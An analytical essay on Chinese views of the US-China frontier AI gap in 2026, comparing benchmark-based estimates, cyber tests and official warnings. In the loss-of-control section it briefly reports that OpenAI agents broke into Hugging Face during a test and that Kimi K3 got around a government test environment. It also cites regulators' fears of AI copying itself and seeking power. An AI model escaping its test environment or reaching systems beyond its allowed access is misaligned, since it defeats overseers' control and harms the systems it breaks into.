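Writers also borrow approved phrases from one another. In September, Gu Yekai (2026) wrote in the People's Daily article *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* that AI was moving from "passive training" to "autonomous evolution" and that new versions of language models now arrived within weeks. Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, had made the same two points in Qiushi four months earlier, the first in the same words. The two articles are better counted as one judgement. When reading such texts, it helps to look at what the writer has added to the material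 taken from Xi or earlier articles.

Officials may sound more confident in public than they are in private because they want to encourage investors, win over foreign governments or avoid revealing a weakness to Washington. Most of the briefings they receive are secret, but *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) provides the English text of one lecture on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature. The lecture is far too old to show what officials are hearing about current models.

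### Yu Xiaohui on catching up

Yu's article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape"), appeared in Qiushi in mid-May. It is unusually technical for a Party journal. Yu's argument about speed has three steps:

1. AI is moving from passive training to self-evolution, and in some fields it has reached human or even superhuman ability.
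2. Developers used to take years to replace a model. One classic system for recognising objects in images went two years between upgrades. According to CAICT's monitoring, the cycle for top models has shortened since 2024 from months to weeks.
3. This pace has changed the competition. China's leading companies and research teams can often match and overtake others in key technologies within one or two cycles, which Yu says has not been true of any earlier technological revolution.

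As evidence for the first step, Yu cites larger models, better algorithms and chips, and faster releases of new versions. Human researchers could have produced all of these, so they do not show that models are improving themselves. But the idea was already familiar in the industry. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views on the subject.

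The third step is the nearest Yu comes in this passage to an estimate of the gap. It can be turned into time:

delay = number of cycles behind × length of a cycle

If developers replace their top models every eight weeks, one or two cycles is about two to four months, much less than the seven months that the economist Luo Zhiheng estimated in March. But Yu is writing about individual technologies, such as a way of training a model to reason, while Luo is writing about whole models. A company can reproduce each new technique within weeks and still sell a weaker model if it has fewer chips or poorer data. CAICT's own tests had found Chinese models clearly behind in reasoning only five months earlier.

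Shorter release cycles can also make a follower look better than it is. If cycles shrink from six months to eight weeks and Chinese companies stay two versions behind, their delay falls from a year to about four months.

Yu presents rapid renewal as an advantage for companies that are catching up. But it could equally help the leader if models contribute to their own development, as Qi Ruifeng argued in December.

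Yu is more cautious about relying on scale. He writes that spending more on larger models still generally improves results, but with diminishing returns, so efficiency matters more. His example is DeepSeek, which reached the level of top models at low cost. He adds that the price of running mainstream models has fallen by 99 per cent in three years. His argument implies that the American advantage in money and chips is worth less than its size suggests. Two months later, however, Moonshot came much closer to the American leaders with a model nearly three times as large as its predecessor.

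Qiushi's readers include the officials who decide what to fund, so Yu had reason to present the race as one China could win. In China Daily in October, after he had left the presidency, he was more critical of Chinese models.

### The Qiushi–CCID survey

Two weeks before Yu's article, Qiushi published a survey of China's AI industry by its own economics editors and CCID, the industry ministry's other research institute. In it, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) place China in the "first tier" and say it has a critical opportunity to move from running alongside the leaders to running ahead of them. They also write that the gap between Chinese models and the best international ones keeps narrowing in performance, training efficiency and multimodal ability, and that China has caught up or taken the lead in some fields.

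These statements are somewhat inconsistent, since a country already running alongside the leaders should not have much of a gap left to narrow. The survey doesn't give the size of the gap or name the fields in which China leads, so readers can't check either statement.

It reports that eight of the world's ten best open-weight models were Chinese, and that Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads of open models in 2025. The first figure leaves out China's strongest competitors, because American companies keep most of their best models closed.

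Guo and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V4 performs as well as top international models, and that API access to it costs less than 1 per cent as much as access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American government's evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Anthropic had also announced a stronger model than GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, three weeks before the survey appeared, but it was not on public sale.

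The survey says that China has a significant advantage of scale in computing power and data. It puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. This figure means little without the precision of the numbers used, because chips do more operations a second with less precise numbers. If it refers to 16-bit numbers, as is common in such counts, the national total equals roughly 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which manages about a million billion operations a second. By CAICT's count, xAI's Colossus data centre alone had 230,000 chips, so all of China's capacity would match about eight such centres. That is a great deal of computing power but hardly a clear advantage over the United States.

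The survey's account of self-improvement is vague too. The researchers visited a laboratory where a model criticised its own work over several rounds, without human help, and became much better at difficult programming problems. They don't name the laboratory or say how much the model improved.

Zhou Li's September essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), gives evidence that the gap between Chinese and American frontier models keeps narrowing. Kimi K3 had ranked fourth among 189 models on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a CyberGym test in which a model looks for security flaws in code it can read, and Zhou reports that this was higher than the scores of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

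Zhou chose results on which Chinese models did well, but at least one looked less favourable a month later, when Artificial Analysis made its tests harder and even the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came only 12th. Zhou also claims a much smaller price advantage than the survey does. Zhou says Chinese open-weight models cost a fraction of the price of comparable American ones, in some cases between a tenth and a twentieth. Even a twentieth is five times the survey's 1 per cent. The two texts compare different models, but the difference is a reason not to generalise from DeepSeek's price.

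### Warnings about loss of control

Before Mythos and the other American models of 2026 appeared, Chinese regulators were warning that AI might escape human control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the warning to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap.

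In July 2026, Qiushi's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It names GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and mentions a more capable model that the company had not released. Zhong compares the agents to a student who climbs out of an examination room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

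Zhong criticises American policy, saying it relies on the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong does not doubt that OpenAI had a stronger model in reserve or that the two models could do what the company said. Zhong also explains that OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' restrictions for the test, and cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

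In the September People's Daily article, Gu saw the danger differently, comparing AI to a fine horse that needs a rider. Gu argued that AI has no autonomous consciousness, so whether it does good or harm depends on the people who use it and their aims.

Qiushi's November essay went much further, warning that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It said that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese AI policy researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

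The essay quotes Xi twice, but not in this warning, so the warning appears to be the journal's own addition. The claim that models already show signs of escaping is also stronger than the regulators' language about what future AI might do. Qiushi's website repeated the warning word for word on November 27, so it is unlikely that the editors had overlooked the sentence or later regretted it.

What the warning implies about American AI is less clear, because the essay names no American company or model. "Frontier models" could include Chinese ones, since Kimi K3 had got around a British government institute's test environment in August. Qiushi's website had blamed American models in July, so the journal's editors probably had them in mind. But nothing in the essay suggests that they thought an American company was close to an intelligence explosion.

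A second possible explanation is that describing a danger no country can handle alone supports the essay's case for governing AI through the United Nations and a new Chinese-backed organisation. The essay's proposals are mild for a text that mentions human extinction. It recommends beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and doesn't call for slower development. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, but timing alone doesn't explain the warning, because the website repeated it after the meeting.

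Citing the World Bank, the essay says that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of the world's large models and 91 per cent of venture capital in AI. China officially counts itself as a developing country, so taken literally, this leaves it and all other developing countries with 13 per cent of the models between them. Yet in April the same journal had put China in the first tier. Its editors stressed Chinese strength when writing about industry and poor countries' disadvantage when writing about global governance.

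### Concern about Mythos

Officials and state media have been more direct about Mythos than about the gap in general. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials feared Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons. Accounts of the report describe its sources only as people familiar with the matter. They don't say how many sources there were, whether they worked for the Chinese government or which ministries the worried officials belonged to.

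Such sources may have wanted Americans to read this because it could discourage sanctions. Washington had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers accused of stealing intellectual property. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, China had no immediate plan to act against American developers but was preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved first. Xi was also due to visit the United States on September 24, and The Next Web writes that Beijing wanted a "win-win" tone at AI talks expected before then.

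Two other sources make the reported fear more believable. The first is a June article in the Global Times, *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (2026) ("China launches 'Rock Shield' against new kinds of cyberattack"), on an internet security conference in China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told the newspaper that without a new response, China faced a "second one-way transparency". He apparently meant that outsiders could see flaws in China's systems that China itself could not. He also said China needed a Mythos of its own.

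At the conference, security companies, technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure launched a joint defence programme called Rock Shield, which covers chips, operating systems, databases and cloud computing. The Global Times likened it to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The operators' participation is better evidence of real concern than Zhou's statements, because he sells security products and benefits from alarm, while the operators have to pay for better defences.

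The newspaper also says that the American government coordinated Glasswing. A Chinese official who accepted this would see Mythos as an instrument of the state, and so as a greater threat than a product one company had chosen to withhold. But American policy was less unified than that, since Washington had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, according to The Next Web.

The Ministry of State Security usually keeps its assessments secret. But on September 13 its head, Chen Yixin, warned in an article for a government outlet that Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and similar American models might seriously endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services, The Straits Times reported. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the article as a rare official text that lists six dangers of AI.

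Chen's article is the most direct official judgement of American capability in 2026. He signed it as a minister and named two models, eleven days before the planned visit, when his government reportedly wanted a friendly atmosphere. But he published no tests or intelligence to support his judgement, and his ministry stands to gain from alarm. Caixin's summary presents the article as part of carrying out the five-year plan's national security reforms, in which the ministry has an interest.

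The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast between China's public enthusiasm for open AI and its private fear of one closed model. A state newspaper had published similar fears in June, two months before Bloomberg's report, and the minister repeated them under his own name in September. Much of the apparent difference between public and private views comes from the subject under discussion. Chinese publications express confidence in the industry as a whole but anxiety about the security of the country's software.

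The two attitudes are compatible. Ten days after Chen's article, Zhou Li wrote that a Chinese model had beaten Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. Even if that is true, a Chinese power station is still vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the operator hasn't repaired. Two countries with equally good hacking models can both be in danger. Chen's warning is therefore good evidence that he considers American models powerful, but weak evidence that he thinks China is far behind.

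### What policy implies

Policies can reveal beliefs that officials do not state, but only if a government with different beliefs would have acted differently. The strength of the evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the policy if the belief is held ÷ chance if it is not)

Most of China's AI diplomacy in 2026 is weak evidence of how far ahead Chinese leaders think the United States is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside observer thinks they are equally likely to see the American lead as large or small. Leaders who saw a large lead might have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to talks on AI, and leaders who saw a small lead a 70 per cent chance. News of an agreement would then raise the observer's estimate of the probability that they see a large lead only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

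In July, Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to monitor the risks in the technology and from its use. He compared AI to a horse that had to run fast and steadily. His four main points were openness, safety, respect for different civilisations and better global governance.

The same month, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. The two governments also continued the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to in May. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and more talks were due in September. Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had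 agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting was short and added little.

| Policy | Belief about American AI that it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech | Frontier models, many of them American, could become hard to control | Regulators had said so since 2024, and China was seeking support for its new international AI organisation |
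| Possible limits on foreign access | American models are not far enough ahead to make Chinese ones worthless to rivals | Bargaining power after the American export-control order in June, or fear of misuse |
| Government dialogue | American AI is strong enough to be dangerous in a crisis | A wish for smoother relations, for fewer export controls, or for protection against accidents on either side |
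| Preparing countermeasures | New American restrictions could do real harm | Ordinary planning for a trade dispute |

Xi's speech reveals the least about the gap, because a leader could say the same things whether China was ahead or behind. Qiushi's November essay, presented as following his four points, reveals a little more in a passage that objects to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI. Chinese leaders would have less reason to complain about American controls if they thought the blocked chips and models made no difference. But governments also object to restrictions on principle, and the complaint doesn't show how large Chinese leaders think the difference is.

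By contrast, the regulators who reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models probably thought those models were valuable even to countries that could buy American ones, because a government normally protects a technology only if others would want it. But they were only considering limits, which would work poorly for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies that foreigners have already downloaded. China was also still promoting open models abroad. By mid-September, Xi had proposed that the BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI, according to a Caixin headline.

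The agreement on military decisions would appeal to a Chinese leadership that believed it was behind in AI, but also to one that believed the two countries were level and feared an accident. If American AI can choose targets faster than Chinese AI, a rule that people must take part slows both countries to human speed and removes some of the American advantage. The Americans accepted the rule too. Xi had also agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, long before Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber existed.

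## Whether Chinese and American estimates of the gap agree

In October 2026, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, as saying that China was about two to three months behind the United States. The American estimates with the best-documented methods are seven and eight months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models, tests and dates.

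### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of only about two months.

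CAISI ran nine benchmarks from five fields and combined the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. To convert the gap in ability into months, CAISI plots the best released models from each country by date and fits a trend line to each group. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one.

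CAISI gives each field the same weight, however many benchmarks it contains:

| Benchmark | Field | Share of total weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyberattack | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
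| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics competitions (average) | Mathematics | 20% | 96% | 94% | 98% |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks: science problems and all three mathematics competitions. It fell far behind on cyberattack, abstract reasoning and PortBench, to which CAISI gave half the total weight. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, those three would have made up a third of the total, and DeepSeek would have looked closer to the frontier. Neither weighting is obviously right, but the mathematics competitions do little to separate these models because they all score close to the maximum.

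### Objections to the test

At least one Chinese commentator accepted the eight-month figure. Xie Zefeng (2026) repeated it in June in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* ("The computing power problem behind the US-China AI contest"), without questioning it or naming CAISI, and blamed the gap on China's shortage of advanced chips.

CAISI notes that it estimated DeepSeek's cyberattack score from only some of the tasks, so a fifth of the total weight rests on incomplete data. CAISI may also have an interest in the result, because it belongs to the department that administers America's chip export controls, and a long Chinese delay suggests that the controls are working. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand and published the results on which DeepSeek did well.

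The strongest reason to trust CAISI over DeepSeek is that two of the nine benchmarks use questions that are not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. For the other, ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, but tuning it to questions the developer has never seen is much harder. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public software benchmark and by 16 on PortBench. That difference is consistent with tuning but does not prove it, because the two benchmarks involve different kinds of programming.

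An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern in more data. Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, they set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first reached each score to when an open-weight model did. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The results were almost the same when they counted only Chinese open-weight models.

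They also list reasons why private tests may exaggerate the gap:

- **Hosting.** Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose software may make the models perform slightly worse. This objection has little force against CAISI, which ran DeepSeek on rented chips and checked that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores.
- **Leaks.** Testers have to send the questions to a closed model's developer in order to get answers. American companies could therefore have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This applies to CAISI's test, where those puzzles have a fifth of the weight.
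- **Luck.** The first model to reach a given score has often had a good day. If testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky.

Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap in real work is larger than even private tests show, because the big closed developers have more business customers and care less about benchmarks. They call this speculation, but it matches what Yao Shunyu and Zhang Chi said about Chinese developers' fondness for rankings.

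### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI, the American research group whose data CAICT also uses, measures the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the highest score of any Chinese model released by that day.
2. Find the last date on which the best American model was no better than that. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
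3. Count the time since that date.

The gap averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

An example from Epoch's data shows how the method works. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released on September 24, 2025, scored 145.28, the best Chinese result up to then. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.76, which is 1.48 points higher, so it counts as better. Before OpenAI released o3 on April 16, the leading American model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.03 and counts as worse. The gap on September 24 was therefore the 161 days, or 5.3 months, since o3's release. No better Chinese model appeared in the rest of the year, so by December 31 the gap had grown to 259 days, or 8.5 months.

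Small scoring errors can change the estimated gap considerably. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have equaled o3. The gap on September 24 would then have been measured from a later American model, and could have been as short as 77 days. Half a point is well within Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max, which runs from about 140 to 153. The seven-month average is more dependable than the gap on any one day because errors in both directions partly cancel out.

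Zhang Yaqin said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, but the largest gap Epoch found was 14 months. If Epoch is right, Chinese developers have caught up by less than Zhang thinks.

### Close in score, far apart in time

A gap between models can sound very different in points than in months, as Qwen3-Max and o3 show. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the 1.48 points between the two models equal a little over one month of progress. But Alibaba released Qwen3-Max more than five months after OpenAI released o3, and it still scored slightly lower. A writer could therefore truthfully report either that the models were almost equal or that China was at least five months behind.

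When progress is fast, a short delay can also mean a large gap in capability. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about eight points behind the best closed ones since January, with an average delay of four months. A gain of eight points would normally take seven months, so the leading models had probably improved much faster than usual. Epoch was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, but it notes that almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so the result is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries.

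In CAISI's three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was 2 per cent below GPT-5.5's. A newspaper that used only those results could have reported a smaller gap than Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent, although CAISI put the delay at eight months.

### Estimates after Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16 contradicted many American estimates of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in believing China was six to twelve months behind. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months.

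Some Americans then concluded that the lead had almost gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (2026) that K3 was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but Clark's suspicion is consistent with Moonshot's admission about user experience.

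An anonymous blogger showed how much of this dispute depends on the choice of index. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's delay in two ways:

| Index | What it emphasises | K3's delay | Delay according to longer-term trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Work by agents and short programming tasks (58% of the weight) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
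| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability, allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

scaling01 calculated K3's preliminary Epoch score from a few benchmarks. The score was low partly because K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model then seven months old. This fits CAICT's finding that Chinese models are weakest in hard reasoning. The Artificial Analysis result did not hold on the firm's harder tests in October.

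Both calculations work backwards to when American models were as good as K3. scaling01 also forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. The trend in Chinese scores pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The forward-looking gap is longer because Mythos was a large jump that Chinese developers had yet to match. A forecast of this kind assumes that past rates of improvement will continue, which is a strong assumption given that Kimi K3 had just surprised the industry.

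The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, covers only hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which avoided the refusals that Shanghai AI Laboratory faced. They did not convert the results into a gap in months.

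UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Amodei had estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3's strong general scores do not refute him, because his estimate was about cyber abilities, where the testers found K3 well behind.

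### The estimates side by side

By the autumn, many Americans had returned to estimates of six months or more. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months. Shao Binrui (2026) translated the report for the Chinese magazine *Beijing Cultural Review* as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* ("Hawkish American report makes a rare admission of losses on two fronts").

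| Who | Date | What they compared | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| CAICT | December 2025 | Leading Chinese and foreign language models | Separate abilities | About level in basic ability, clearly behind in reasoning |
| Luo Zhiheng, Yuekai Securities | March 2026 | Frontier language models | Months | About 7 |
| Chi Zhang, Alibaba Cloud | June 2026 | Frontier models, unnamed | Days | 100 |
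| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua | October 2026 | Large models in general | Months | 2 to 3 |
| **American** | | | | |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model each day and earlier American ones | Months | Average 7, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Top model from each country on Arena | Points | 39 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | Months | About 8 |
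| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | Months | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American models | Weeks | "A matter of weeks" |
| CNAS | 2026 | Chinese and American AI systems | Months | 3 to 12 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best LiveBench score from each country | Per cent | About 3 |
| Dan Wang | November 2026 | Leading developers | Months | 6 to 9 |

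Estimates by Zhang Yaqin and Dan Wang, made a month apart, differ by about five months. Estimates by Fedasiuk and Mowshowitz, two Americans judging the same model, differ by almost as much. The smallest estimate in the table is American. Luo, a Chinese economist, estimates seven months, the same as Epoch's average.

The Chinese and American estimates differ in method. The Chinese estimates in days or months are individual judgements, and none of the three men explained how he reached his number. Epoch and CAISI published their calculations, so others can check them. A Chinese newspaper and an American one that both report Bloomberg's 3 per cent are repeating the same American figure, not giving separate estimates.

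### Direction and unreleased models

Opinion within each country is also divided on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In China, Cai Cuihong says it is narrowing, while Tang Jie warned in January that it might be widening. Among outside analysts, Ihle and colleagues found that open-weight models were closest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had fallen further behind since. The British institute found that these models were catching up in hacking. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on one index and never on the other.

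Mowshowitz suggests how both sides could be right. He thinks China is fewer months behind than it used to be, but that each month now contains more progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month delay amounts to 7 points. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included, and at that rate the same delay amounts to 12.5 points.

Some people in both countries consider unreleased models when estimating the gap. The opening post of an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is < 2 months*, compared Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The commenter argued that this difference alone raised the true gap to about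 six months. Tang apparently made a similar point in January.

The effect can be large even for a model that eventually goes on sale. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, four months before customers could use it. Qwen3-Max was about nine months (278 days) behind o3 counting from the announcement, rather than about five months (161 days) counting from the release. The version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it sold, so nine months is an upper estimate for this pair. Neither Epoch nor CAISI corrects for this, so their figures are estimates of the gap between products.

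### Causes

Chinese and American analysts largely agree that computing power is China's greatest handicap. They disagree about how large the gap is, but again not along national lines. Wang's figure, that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, falls within the range of Chinese estimates. Xie writes that Meta alone has more computing power than all of China's AI companies together. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

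American and Chinese commentators do not always take their own government's side on distillation. After K3 appeared, two Americans, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation could not account for the model. Ball's remark deserves some weight because it helps a competitor and weakens OpenAI's own complaint about Chinese distillation. Xie, writing in China a month earlier, said DeepSeek and other Chinese developers could cut costs only by distilling. Xie exaggerates, since DeepSeek has also published ways of making models cheaper to train and run.

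In 2025 Americans had also named regulation as a cause of the gap. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's rules probably slowed only those Chinese AI developers making products for the public, and were unlikely to hold back frontier work. The Chinese developers who spoke in Beijing in January 2026 gave other reasons.

### The importance of AGI

Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to improve industry, medicine, science, education and government, and that AGI was not their goal. He cited the national AI plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI use across the economy. Lu Chuanying similarly describes a Chinese path built on infrastructure. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

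Volz and Metz describe the contest in starker terms, as a race that both sides regard as decisive for military, technological and economic power. That is hard to reconcile with the view that China cares mainly about putting AI into factories and hospitals, though a government could seek a decisive advantage from AI without believing in AGI. If Chan is right, Beijing can tolerate being six months behind, because a six-month-old model is good enough for most factories, but six months could matter enormously if the race is decisive.

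China's leading developers, such as Zhipu with its plan for AGI research, fit the second reading better than its ministries do. A statement about what "China" wants may therefore be true of the state planning agency but not of the companies whose models Epoch and CAISI measure.

Americans also disagree about how much AGI should count. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains that Americans judge the race by benchmarks, the size of data centres and the expected date of AGI, all areas where they are strong. It says China overtook competitors in other industries by selling adequate products at very low prices, and expects it to do the same in AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also objects to rankings but hopes to spread the benefits of AI, while the think tank wants the United States to take Chinese competition more seriously.

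### Danger from the other side

China and the United States differ most clearly over what makes the other's AI dangerous, and each tends to fear the kind of model the other specialises in.

American worries centre on Chinese models that anyone can download. CNAS argues that once a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, the United States can no longer control its use. It notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. It also notes that low prices may make foreign companies dependent on Chinese AI. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. In an essay about 2028, Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies keep getting American computing power and catch up, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and use the best models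 for automated repression.

Chinese worries centre on American models that nobody in China can obtain, such as Mythos, which the state security minister has warned about. *Beijing Cultural Review* adds an economic and political fear in its introduction to the translated CNAS report. It says the United States uses its control of computing, payments, satellite navigation and software as a weapon, for instance by restricting Russia's access to software after the invasion of Ukraine. The magazine argues that Chinese AI threatens this monopoly and that Americans cite security threats to justify suppressing China. It tells readers to treat the report as a guide to how Americans think, not as a statement of fact.

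These fears do not depend much on the size of the gap. CNAS thinks China may be as much as a year behind but is still alarmed, because a year-old downloadable model can help someone attack a hospital's computers. A Chinese official who believed Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months would still have reason to fear Mythos, because a small gap would not make China's software any safer.
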